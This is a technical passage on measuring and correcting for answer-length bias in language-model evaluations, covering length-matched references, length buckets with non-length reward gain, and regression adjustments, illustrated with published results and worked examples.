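The filter left 286 of 2,000 news articles and 276 of 2,000 how-to articles, or about 14% of each set. The judges still rarely chose the human summary. This suggests that greater length was not the main reason they preferred the models' summaries, as long as the models kept close to 100 words. Whether they did is worth checking, because most of the summarizers were small models, the kind that Xiao and colleagues found unreliable at keeping to a set length.

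Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply only to articles with human summaries in this range. In addition, the models wrote 100 words because they were asked to, whereas the people may have done so because that length suited the article.

### Matching the reference to the tested answer

AlpacaEval's fixed reference answers average 364 words, so a model that writes short answers is usually compared with a longer one. Hu and colleagues designed AdapAlpaca to choose a reference similar in length to the model's answer instead, because they think length affects verdicts mainly by adding information.

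GPT-4 first answered all 805 AlpacaEval instructions five times, each time within a different 200-word length range. To test a model, the evaluator counts the words in its answer, picks GPT-4's answer from the same range as the reference, and asks the judge to compare the two. A 150-word answer is compared with the reference from the 0–200 range, and a 450-word answer with the one from 400–600.

The method changes only the reference answer, so it estimates how the tested model compares with GPT-4 at the tested model's own lengths. Dubois and colleagues instead asked how a tested model compares with the baseline at the baseline's lengths.

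Hu and colleagues also compared the new references with the ordinary ones:

| Requested range | Average words written | Win rate against ordinary reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

AdapAlpaca matches lengths only roughly. It compares a 210-word answer with a reference from a set that averages 355 words, nearly as long as the ordinary references, so for answers of 200 to 400 words it hardly differs from AlpacaEval. The references also vary in quality, and those of 800 to 1,000 words do worse than those of 600 to 800. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes GPT-4 can maintain its quality at every length.

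They used AdapAlpaca to find out how much of the improvement from DPO depends on longer answers. They tested the TÜLU 2 family of open models before and after DPO. The gains below are in percentage points of win rate.

| Model size | Average words before and after DPO | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 204, 283 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 193, 277 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
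| 70 billion | 184, 267 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remains, so DPO probably did improve these models beyond making their answers longer. The exact share is less certain because answers from before and after training were compared with different references. If an answer grows from 190 to 210 words, it moves from the weakest set of references to a much stronger one, so the comparison understates the improvement. An answer that grows from 210 to 350 words keeps the same reference but is now closer to it in length, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Narrower ranges would reduce both errors.

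Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work with language models to judge the same comparisons. The comparisons covered three models, each prompted in three ways: for brief answers, for detailed answers, and for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. Win rates based on GPT-4's judgments differed from those based on human judgments by 2.3 to 5.4 points on AlpacaEval, and by about 1 point in all nine cases on AdapAlpaca.

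This is good evidence that GPT-4 is a better substitute for human judges when the answers are of similar length, but not that people are indifferent to length. GPT-4's brief answers won only 10.8% of human comparisons against the ordinary references, and 29.6% against the length-matched ones. The human judges evidently favored the longer references strongly, and AdapAlpaca removes much of that advantage whether or not the extra text was useful.

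### Telling the judge to allow for length

Wu and colleagues left most summaries at their natural lengths and changed the labelers' instructions instead. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, they asked labelers to imagine that the writers had been given budgets of exactly 100 and 200 tokens, and to choose the summary that made better use of its budget. They wanted to avoid training policies that always write as much as the cap allows.

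This measures something different from $D_{\text{cut}}$ and $D_{\text{ask}}$. Let $m_x(\ell)$ be the score that the labeler expects of a decent $\ell$-token answer to prompt $x$. The labeler then prefers B's answer if

$$S_x(B, L_x(B)) - m_x(L_x(B)) > S_x(A, L_x(A)) - m_x(L_x(A))$$

Policies don't have to write at unfamiliar lengths, and only the few answers that exceed the cap lose their endings. But the result depends on $m_x$, which exists only in the labeler's mind. A labeler who has seen few good 100-token summaries of a passage may expect too little of one and therefore favor short summaries.

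A policy also gets no credit under this instruction for choosing a suitable length. On how-to questions in the earlier example, B scores 0.8 with 300 tokens and A scores 0.5 with 100. A labeler who expects exactly those scores at those lengths would call it a tie, even though B's readers can bleed their radiators and A's readers may not be able to. The problem is smaller for summaries, where a reader or an app often sets the length in advance.

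Wu and colleagues report that length had an insignificant effect on judged quality, so they made no further correction. We would expect this result if the labelers followed the instruction, but it would also happen if some gave long summaries too much credit and others too little. An evaluator could look for such differences by giving every labeler the same few pairs of good summaries, one short and one long, and comparing their choices.

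## Comparing answers within length buckets

Sorting answers into length buckets leaves them as the policies wrote them, which avoids the problems of cutting answers or asking for a stated length. It also takes little extra work, because it can reuse existing answers and scores. The drawback is that the evaluator doesn't control which answers fall into each bucket.

### Length brackets in summarization

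Summarization researchers ran into this problem early. Their usual automatic score, ROUGE-1, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference. Adding words to a summary can raise recall but never lower it. One shared task dealt with this by cutting every summary at 75 characters. Later evaluators switched to F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, hoping to compare systems with different output lengths more fairly.

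F1 also depends on length. Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, tested a summarizer that copies the first words of a news sentence. The sentences averaged about 30 words and the reference headlines about 8. Copying 18 words instead of 8 raised F1 by 4.2 points, even though both versions choose words by the same rule. Summaries from published systems for the same task averaged 9 to 15 words, so length may account for some of the reported differences between the systems.

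Schumann and colleagues proposed that researchers report each system's average output length and compare only systems in the same length bracket. This works for a leaderboard with many entries, but not for a developer whose training has raised a policy's average output from 100 tokens to 230, because the two versions fall into different brackets. The developer can still compare them by sorting individual answers into brackets instead of whole systems, provided that some answers from the two versions are equally long.

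### How to calculate non-length reward gain

Singhal and colleagues sort individual answers. They take answers from the supervised baseline and from the trained policy, score them with the reward model, and place them in buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket they subtract the baseline's mean reward from the trained policy's. They then average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it from both policies together. The result is the non-length reward gain:

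$$\text{NRG} = \frac{\sum_k (n_{A,k}+n_{B,k})\,(\bar R_{B,k}-\bar R_{A,k})}{\sum_k (n_{A,k}+n_{B,k})}$$

Here $A$ is the baseline, $B$ is the trained policy, $n_{A,k}$ and $n_{B,k}$ are how many answers each has in bucket $k$, and $\bar R_{A,k}$ and $\bar R_{B,k}$ are the mean rewards of those answers. This is the bucket average $K$ from earlier, with the reward as the score. Dividing it by the total gain $\Delta R$ gives the share of the improvement that Singhal and colleagues attribute to features other than length.

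Suppose each policy writes 100 answers, with these invented results:

| Length in tokens | Baseline answers | Baseline mean reward | Trained answers | Trained mean reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100–119 | 30 | 0.4 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 120–139 | 10 | 0.8 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The baseline's mean reward over all its answers is 0.20 and the trained policy's is 0.65, so the total gain is 0.45. The buckets hold 70, 60 and 70 answers, so

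$$\text{NRG} = \frac{70(0.2)+60(0.1)+70(0)}{200} = 0.10$$

and the ratio is 0.10 to 0.45, or 22%.

The remaining 0.35 comes from training having shifted half of the policy's answers from the shortest bucket to the longest. The midpoint of the two policies' mean rewards is 0.1 in the shortest bucket and 0.8 in the longest, and half of that 0.7 gap is 0.35. The total gain splits exactly this way when both policies wrote the same number of answers and every bucket contains answers from both.

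### Results on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD, and compared each with its supervised baseline on 500 answers per dataset. They repeated the training with a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the baseline.

| Training data | Total gain, standard PPO | Non-length gain, standard PPO | Ratio, standard PPO | Ratio, higher KL penalty |
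|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

Each dataset has its own reward model with its own scale, so only the ratios are comparable between rows.

According to the paper's text, length explains 70% to 90% of the improvement on WebGPT and RLCD. Subtracting the ratios in its table from 100% gives a wider range, with 98% for WebGPT and 73% for RLCD under standard training, and 85% and 81%, respectively, under the higher penalty. The range in the text therefore understates the WebGPT result under standard training, although the paper's next sentence gives the 2% figure.

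The ratios are also less certain than they look. Average rewards in another of the paper's tables imply a total gain on WebGPT of 0.70 instead of 0.82 under standard training, and 0.39 instead of 0.20 under the higher penalty. Different samples of answers might explain the mismatch. If 0.39 is right and the non-length gain of 0.03 is unchanged, the ratio under the higher penalty is about 8%, not 15%. The non-length gain on WebGPT is tiny either way, but the ratios are too uncertain to conclude much from the difference between 2% and 15%.

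### When the policies rarely write at the same length

Singhal and colleagues added the runs with the higher penalty because the baseline and the standard PPO policy had few buckets in common on WebGPT and Stack Exchange. For these runs, they raised the penalty coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12.

The higher penalty improved the overlap on WebGPT, where the new policy averaged 120 tokens instead of 230. But this is a different policy from the standard PPO policy, and the judges found it worse, preferring it in only 45% of comparisons between the two. Its non-length gain was 0.03, barely more than the standard policy's 0.02, and the ratio rose mainly because the total gain was much smaller. On Stack Exchange, the higher penalty did little for the overlap, since it reduced the average only from 257 tokens to 250, still well above the baseline's 203.

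The Stack Exchange result has a further problem. The experimenters stopped every answer at 256 tokens, so the standard policy's average of 257 (presumably including an end marker) means that nearly all its answers reached the cap. Most of the comparison must therefore have been in the top bucket, between these answers and the baseline answers that also reached the cap. Answers cut off at the same point look equally long even if they would have ended at different lengths. Singhal and colleagues mention that the Stack Exchange policy tends to write without limit after training, so many of its answers would have continued.

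They suggest two reasons for the higher ratio on Stack Exchange. The baseline's answers were already close to the cap, which left little reward to gain from writing more, and the reward on technical questions may depend more on features other than length. If the first reason is correct, the 53.4% is partly an artifact of the cap, which limits the gain from length and so raises the share from everything else, even if the content is no better.

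There is some evidence for the second reason too. The Stack Exchange reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.55, compared with 0.72 for WebGPT and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy on Stack Exchange data after removing the surplus of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. Its outputs averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the baseline's, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy, so the Stack Exchange votes evidently contain something other than length for a policy to learn.

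Some models' response lengths differ too much for any choice of buckets to help. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on short rewritten answers, whose median response was 77 tokens. In the main experiment, three quarters of the original model's responses reached the 700-token cap, so its median was at least 700. In a smaller run with a higher cap, its median was 737.

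The same study shows that a correlation can mislead when groups don't overlap in length. Across six fine-tuned versions of the model, median response length correlated at −0.965 with how often the model answered ambiguous questions in a test of social bias. But a single gap between the versions that wrote briefly and those that wrote at length made up 93% of the range of lengths, so the correlation reflected only the difference between the two groups. In a separate experiment, the researchers assigned target lengths instead of sorting responses by the length the model chose.

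If a cap is unavoidable, the evaluator can at least put the capped answers in their own bucket and report how many answers each policy has in every bucket. Readers can then see which comparisons are based on only a few answers.

### Empty buckets

The non-length gain excludes any bucket with answers from only one policy, but the total gain includes those answers, so the ratio's numerator and denominator are computed on different sets of answers.

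In the invented example, suppose the trained policy's 60 longest answers had 160–179 tokens instead of 120–139, and a mean reward of 1.0. Only the two shorter buckets now contain answers from both policies. The trained policy's other 40 answers are unchanged, but the non-length gain rises from 0.10 to 0.15 because the evaluator has dropped the bucket in which the trained policy had no advantage. The total gain rises to 0.57, and the ratio rises from 22% to 27%.

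Calculating the total gain from the shared buckets alone makes the two quantities comparable. Here the total gain is 0.29, and the ratio becomes 53%. This accurately describes the shared buckets, but they contain only 40% of the trained policy's answers. A ratio is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the share of answers the shared buckets cover.

### Bucket width and weights

Two answers in a 20-token bucket can still differ by 19 tokens. If training has made a policy write more, its answers will tend to be longer than the baseline's within each bucket, so the non-length gain still includes some of the effect of length.

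On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 while the average length rose by 130 tokens, which is about 0.006 of reward per additional token. If length caused nearly all of that increase, an average difference of about three tokens within the buckets would produce the entire non-length gain of 0.02, so the true non-length gain could easily be zero.

Narrower buckets reduce the leftover difference but contain fewer answers, which makes the means noisier. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the mean reward at each exact length varied too much to be useful, so they used 25-token buckets. In their experiments, rewards rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened out. For a reward model like theirs, narrow buckets below 100 tokens and wider ones above would make sense. This matters for RLCD, where the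 policies of Singhal and colleagues averaged 59 and 94 tokens, so they wrote mostly at lengths where a few tokens may change the reward noticeably.

An evaluator can also pool the answers from both policies and set the boundaries so that each bucket holds the same number of answers. This makes the noise more even across buckets, but it makes buckets wide where answers are sparse.

The choice of weights can matter more than the bucket width. In the original three-bucket example, weighting the differences by the baseline's answers gives a non-length gain of 0.15, or 33% of the total. Weighting them by the trained policy's answers gives 0.05, or 11%. Weighting them by the combined count gives 0.10, which is the average of the two because each policy wrote 100 answers.

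The baseline's bucket weights suit a developer who plans to hold the new policy to the old lengths. The trained policy's weights suit someone who has accepted the longer answers and wants to know how much better they are than the baseline's answers of the same length. Weights based on the combined count suit neither situation, and they change if the evaluator samples more answers from one policy than from the other.

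Weighting by combined counts also gives too much influence to lopsided buckets. A bucket with 99 trained answers and one baseline answer counts as much as a bucket with 50 of each, although its difference depends on a single baseline answer. Weighting by $n_{A,k}n_{B,k}/(n_{A,k}+n_{B,k})$ instead gives the balanced bucket a weight of 25 and the lopsided one 0.99. These weights minimize the noise if individual scores vary about equally in every bucket and for both policies. They also concentrate the estimate on lengths that both policies use often, which may not be the lengths the developer cares about.

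### Equal length, different prompts

Better weights don't help if the answers in a bucket respond to different prompts. In the example of lookups and how-to questions, policy B had an advantage of 0.20 in the 100-token bucket even though it was no better than A on either kind of prompt at that length.

*Sample More to Think Less* (2025) measured this kind of selection in Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons at length. It compared two ways of training the model on mathematics. GRPO trains the model on every answer in a sampled group, while GFPO samples a larger group and trains the model only on a chosen part of it, such as the shortest answers. It tested both versions on AIME 25, a set of competition problems, with 32 answers per problem.

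Among answers of up to 5,000 tokens, the GRPO policy was right 100% of the time and the GFPO policies about 97%, but the GFPO policies were answering much harder problems. The supervised baseline had failed about 2% of the time on the problems that GRPO answered within this length, and 16% to 18% of the time on those that GFPO did. GRPO's slightly higher accuracy in this bucket therefore doesn't show that it is better at short lengths.

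One remedy is to group the problems by difficulty first. *Sample More to Think Less* sorts the problems into quarters by the baseline's failure rate, then sorts each policy's answers to the harder problems into quarters by length. In the longest quarter of answers to hard problems, GFPO's accuracy was 66.7% and GRPO's was 52.1%.

This holds difficulty roughly equal but no longer length, because each policy's answers are split into quarters separately. The longest quarter averaged 20,800 tokens for GFPO and 23,800 for GRPO. The result shows that GFPO's longest attempts succeed more often than GRPO's, but a comparison at equal length needs the same length boundaries for both policies.

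### Comparing within prompt and bucket

The strictest fix is to compare two answers only if they respond to the same prompt and fall in the same bucket. Like any matching by length, this drops the prompts without a match, which can be most of the data. If each policy's answers are spread evenly over ten buckets and the two policies' answer lengths are independent, only about one prompt in ten will produce a match. An evaluation with 500 prompts then shrinks to about 50 pairs, and the margin of error on a win rate grows from about 4 percentage points to about 14.

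Chacón Sartori and García (2026) ran into this in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Rather than two trained policies, they compared two ways of selecting source passages for one model, but matching works the same way. The model answered 200 questions on computer science and 200 on materials science, once with each selection method, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the pairs. They preregistered a comparison of pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 200 characters, and later tried other limits.

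| Largest difference in characters | Win rate, computer science | Win rate, materials science |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.8% | 54.8% |
| 100 | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 400 | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |

In computer science, the tested method's advantage disappears at the 200-character limit, falling from 57.4% to 50.0%. This may not be an effect of length, because only about half of the pairs met the limit, and the 95% confidence interval for the 50.0% runs from 39.8% to 60.4%, which includes the original 57.4%. The matched pairs are therefore compatible with both no advantage and the full original advantage. Chacón Sartori and García sensibly treat the contrast between the two fields as something to follow up.

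A looser split keeps more pairs. *SAGA* (2026) reports on models trained to continue texts in Icelandic and Danish. Native speakers compared the trained models' continuations with the original models'. The trained models' continuations were longer on average, at 16.4 words against 12.8 in Icelandic and 13.0 against 10.2 in Danish. The paper also includes a separate analysis of the pairs in which the trained model's continuation was no longer than the original's.

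| Language | Pairs | Win rate, all pairs | Pairs where trained text is not longer | Win rate in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 48 | 78% | 19 | 77% |
| Danish | 42 | 70% | 14 | 76% |

The win rates leave out ties. A preference for longer text can't explain wins by a text that is no longer than the other, so these wins are fair evidence that the trained models improved in some other way. But there are only 33 such pairs, and the texts in them aren't equally long. The original model may have written more in these cases because it was rambling, which would make them unusually easy for the trained model to win.

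### Reward inside a bucket

Non-length reward gain is measured by the reward model's score, and sorting answers by length doesn't make that score more accurate. PPO trains the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so a gain within the buckets could come from another of the reward model's flaws. Zhao and colleagues note that reward models can also favor particular formats, such as numbered lists and tables. A policy that learned to number its points would show a non-length gain whether or not readers found the numbers useful.

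A reward model can also miss real improvements in an answer. The WebGPT reward model of Singhal and colleagues picked the answer people preferred in only 61.5% of test pairs, when guessing would have given 50%. A model this weak could easily miss a corrected fact, such as the change from paper cups to iron nails in the magnet answer. The 2.0% on WebGPT is therefore good evidence that PPO raised the reward almost entirely by lengthening answers, but much weaker evidence that their content hardly improved.

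Reward models can rely heavily on length. Zhao and colleagues trained ordinary reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B and tested them on pairs of answers that people had ranked. Both models were right about 81% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer. When people had preferred the shorter one, accuracy fell to 57% for the Qwen model and 48% for Gemma. Accuracy on answers of equal length presumably lies in between.

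An evaluator who distrusts the reward model can keep the buckets and score the answers another way. In mathematics this is easy, because a program can check most answers against known solutions. For open-ended questions like those in WebGPT, it probably means paying people to judge the answers. That money is well spent on the shared buckets, where the answers are close in length and a labeler's preference for longer text has little effect.

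## Removing the effect of length by regression

Matching answers by length can leave an evaluator with a tenth of the judged pairs. Regression uses all of them, including pairs whose answers differ greatly in length. The evaluator fits a formula that predicts the verdict from the two policies and the length difference. Setting that difference to zero in the formula then gives the predicted win rate at equal length. The result depends on the choice of formula, especially if few of the judged pairs were close in length.

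### How the adjustment works

A verdict is a win or a loss, so evaluators usually choose logistic regression, which predicts log-odds: the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0. In its simplest form, the model is

$$\log\frac{P(B \text{ wins})}{P(A \text{ wins})} = \theta_B - \theta_A + \gamma z$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two policies, $z$ measures how much longer B's answer is, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the verdict. Without the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a strength for each policy in place of a reward for each answer. Fitting means finding the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. With $z$ at zero, the predicted win rate is

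$$P(B \text{ wins at equal length}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_B-\theta_A)}}$$

Suppose B's strength exceeds A's by 0.4, $\gamma$ is 1, and $z$ is the logarithm of B's length divided by A's. When B's answer is 1.5 times as long as A's, $z$ is about 0.41, so the log-odds of B winning are 0.81 and B wins 69% of the time. At equal length, $z$ is 0, so the log-odds are 0.4 and B wins 60% of the time.

We can estimate $\gamma$ only if the length difference varies across prompts. If B's answer were 1.5 times as long as A's on every prompt, a large $\gamma$ with a small strength difference would fit the data as well as a small $\gamma$ with a large strength difference. In practice, B may write twice as much as A on some prompts and less on others, and the estimate of $\gamma$ is positive if B wins more often on the prompts where it writes more. Because this estimate comes from comparing different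 prompts, it will be too high if B writes more on the kinds of question it is good at. $\gamma$ also doesn't separate a judge's preference for long text from the value of the extra content.

An adjusted win rate can differ from the plain one even if neither policy tends to write more. Suppose B's strength exceeds A's by 1, and $\gamma z$ is 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half. B wins 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 61% overall, but the model predicts 73% at equal length. The plain rate is lower because length decided many of the comparisons regardless of which policy was stronger. So a rise after adjustment doesn't prove that a policy was writing too little.

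### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used this method on their human comparisons. Their regression had two inputs, the identities of the policies and the log length ratio:

$$z = \log\frac{L_B}{L_A}$$

An answer twice as long gives 0.69 and one half as long gives −0.69, so swapping the two policies changes only the sign.

After the adjustment, people's preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained policy over the reference summaries fell about 5 points but stayed near 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between this policy and the supervised baseline of the same size. If that estimate is right, most of the improvement over the baseline came from something other than length, unlike the improvement in reward that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT.

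The two tasks also differed in how long the outputs could get. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens and defined the task as writing good summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. The regression therefore had to correct for fairly small differences in length, within the range the policies produced.

A pair of 25-token summaries and a pair of 45-token summaries both have a log length ratio of zero, so a single adjusted win rate is accurate for both only if the advantage is the same at both lengths. Stiennon and colleagues were therefore right to plot quality against summary length too. The feedback-trained policy beat the supervised baseline and the references across the range, so its advantage was not confined to short or long summaries.

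### When the slopes differ

For news articles, labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between two. Stiennon and colleagues used linear regression here and reported a slope for each policy. The predicted rating of policy $p$ at $\ell$ characters is

$$\hat S_p(\ell) = \bar S_p + b_p\,\frac{\ell-\bar L_p}{100}$$

where $\bar S_p$ is its average rating, $\bar L_p$ its average length and $b_p$ the rating it gains per 100 extra characters.

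One of the methods, lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the article. The references were the highlights that news sites publish with their articles. The last two columns below show the formula's results at each method's average length.

| Summaries | Average characters | Average rating | Slope per 100 characters | Rating at 314 | Rating at 475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 | 5.68 | 6.23 |
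| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 | 5.54 | 5.77 |
| Difference | 161 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Stiennon and colleagues shortened lead-3 to the length of the references and reported the score of 5.68, which they call modestly higher. Lengthening the references to match lead-3 is just as legitimate, and it makes lead-3's advantage more than three times as large. Length explains 80% of the original gap of 0.69 by the first calculation and a third of it by the second. The references would be ahead at lengths below about 243 characters.

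If the regression used a single slope of 0.24 for both methods, halfway between their separate slopes, lead-3 would be ahead by 0.30 at every length. The separate slopes give that lead only at about 395 characters, so the shared slope would give the wrong figure both for a news site with room for 314 characters and for one with room for 475.

The 5.68 is hard to take literally because lead-3 can't be set to produce 314 characters. Its summaries are short only when an article opens with short sentences, so its slope partly reflects differences between kinds of article.

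Some of the gap was also unrelated to length. In 20 of 143 comparisons, labelers had rated lead-3 at least 3 points higher than the reference. Leaving these out would raise the references' relative score by about half a point, which is more than lead-3's whole advantage at either length. Stiennon and colleagues read the 20 references, which arguably explained more than the regression did. They found that 13 omitted a key point, often because highlights are written for people who have seen the headline, and that 10 contained information missing from the article.

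Fitting a separate slope for each model can also reverse a ranking, depending on the length at which the models are compared. T5, a model fine-tuned on news summaries, averaged 316 characters and a rating of 5.92, with a slope of 0.30 points per 100 characters. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback about Reddit summaries averaged 175 characters and a rating of 5.25, with a slope of 0.87. On these slopes, T5 is ahead by 0.25 points at 175 characters, but the feedback-trained policy is ahead by 0.56 at 316.

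The prediction at 175 characters is more believable than the one at 316. T5's summary lengths had a standard deviation of 95 characters, so it probably wrote some summaries of about 175. The other policy's standard deviation was only 30, which puts 316 characters nearly five standard deviations above its average. Stiennon and colleagues interpret the steep slopes as a sign that their feedback-trained policies would do better with longer summaries. This is plausible for slightly longer ones, but the lines can't continue far, because at lead-3's average length the formula predicts a rating of 8.8 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version, on a scale that ends at 7.

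### A separate regression for each pair of policies

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared training on people's preferences with training on preferences supplied by a language model. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on the language model's preferences averaged 164 characters, the one trained on human preferences 161 and the supervised baseline 132. For each pair of policies, they fitted a separate logistic regression of the human verdict on the length ratio:

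$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = a + b\,\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

They then predicted the win rate at a ratio of 1, where the log-odds are $a+b$.

| Task | Comparison | Win rate | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI feedback against baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human feedback against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
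| Helpful dialogue | AI feedback against baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | Human feedback against baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | AI feedback against human feedback | 52% | 50% |

On summaries, the adjustment removes more than half of each trained policy's lead over 50%, while on dialogue most of the lead remains. The adjustment hardly affects the paper's main claim, that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback, because the two kinds of training lengthened summaries by nearly the same amount.

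Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but left it out of their table because neither kind of training improved meaningfully on the baseline after they corrected for length. The table therefore covers tasks on which the training worked, and its adjusted gains are probably larger than a developer should expect on a new dataset.

The adjusted win rates seem to be less stable than the plain ones. In another experiment on summaries, Lee and colleagues again compared a policy trained on human feedback with the baseline. The plain win rate was 74%, close to the 73% in the table, but the adjusted rate was 67%, compared with 61% in the table. Each regression estimates a slope from its own pairs, and errors in the slope carry over to the adjusted win rate.

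Using the plain length ratio instead of its logarithm causes another error. Suppose policies A and B are equally good and the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time. A writes 200 words and B writes 100 on half of the prompts, and they swap lengths on the other half, so each wins 50% overall. The ratios of A's length to B's are 2 and 0.5. Because 1 is closer to 0.5 than to 2, the regression predicts that A wins only 43% at equal length. If the evaluator swaps the policies' names, the regression predicts 43% for B instead. With the log ratio, equal length falls halfway between the two cases and the prediction is 50%.

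Real summaries probably vary less in length than this, so the error would be smaller. But the error lowers the score of whichever policy comes first in the ratio. This may partly explain why the AI feedback policy's score against the human feedback policy fell from 50% to 47%, even though their average lengths differed by only 2%.

Adjusting for length can also raise a score. For a third task, evaluators marked each answer as harmless or harmful without comparing it with another. Lee and colleagues predicted each policy's harmless rate at the baseline's average length. This raised the rate from 76% to 78% for the policy trained on human feedback and from 88% to 91% for the policy trained on AI feedback.

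Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes the regression has learned the true relationship between length and preference. They suggest adding a term to the training objective that makes all the policies write summaries of similar length. This would remove the need for a formula, but the evaluator would then be comparing different policies from the ones people had judged.

### One length coefficient for a whole leaderboard

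Chatbot Arena uses its visitors' votes to rank many models at once. Its operators normally fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, with one strength for each model. For what they call style control, they add coefficients that all models share:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s$$

The $z_s$ are differences between the two answers in length and in three kinds of markdown formatting: lists, headers and bold text. For each feature, the operators divide the difference by the sum, as Li and colleagues do for length, and then rescale the result so that the coefficients are comparable. The original version of their post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), reports these coefficients:

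| Feature | All features | Markdown only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If the rescaling expresses each feature in standard deviations, as is common, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. Each markdown feature has a much smaller effect.

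Adding length to the regression lowers the list coefficient from 0.111 to 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient in the markdown-only regression included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient can be wrong in the same way, because it includes the effect of anything correlated with length that the regression omits.

These are some of the overall ranks before and after each adjustment:

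| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Models can tie for a rank, so a move of one or two places means little. The two "mini" models fell much further than that, and Claude 3 Opus rose much further. On a subset of hard prompts, adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 12th. The post's text also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in the overall ranking it stayed at 6th after the full adjustment, and on hard prompts it rose only from 4th to 3rd.

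On the overall ranking, Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from the markdown adjustment and only two from the length adjustment, although length has by far the largest coefficient. A model's score changes by the coefficient times the typical difference between its answers and its opponents'. Claude 3 Opus presumably used much less formatting than its opponents but wrote only slightly shorter answers, so the markdown adjustment could raise its rank more despite the smaller coefficient.

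LMSYS's example of such an omission is step-by-step reasoning. The model strengths $\beta$ account for each model's average advantage, so the length coefficient doesn't rise merely because strong models write more. But if models win more on the questions where they reason at length, the coefficient rises. The regression then treats some of the benefit of reasoning as an effect of length, and lowers the scores of models that reason more than their opponents.

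### Shared or separate slopes

With a shared coefficient, the same relative increase in length costs every model the same amount, whether the extra words are worked steps or flattery. An evaluator could let the effect differ between models by entering the two lengths separately:

$$\log\frac{P(B \text{ wins})}{P(A \text{ wins})} = \theta_B - \theta_A + \gamma_B \log L_B - \gamma_A \log L_A$$

If $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ are equal, this reduces to the log-ratio model that Stiennon and colleagues used. If they differ and both answers have length $\ell$, the log-odds are $\theta_B-\theta_A+(\gamma_B-\gamma_A)\log\ell$. These log-odds change with $\ell$, so the evaluator again has to choose a length.

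Separate slopes are also noisier, because a new model's slope has to be estimated from the few votes that model has received, while a shared slope can be estimated from all the leaderboard's votes. A shared slope is defensible for a leaderboard, which has to put many models in one order. A developer comparing two policies has less reason to assume one, and can fit the regression with both shared and separate slopes. If the separate slopes clearly differ, the developer should report the predicted win rate at two or three lengths that both policies produce.

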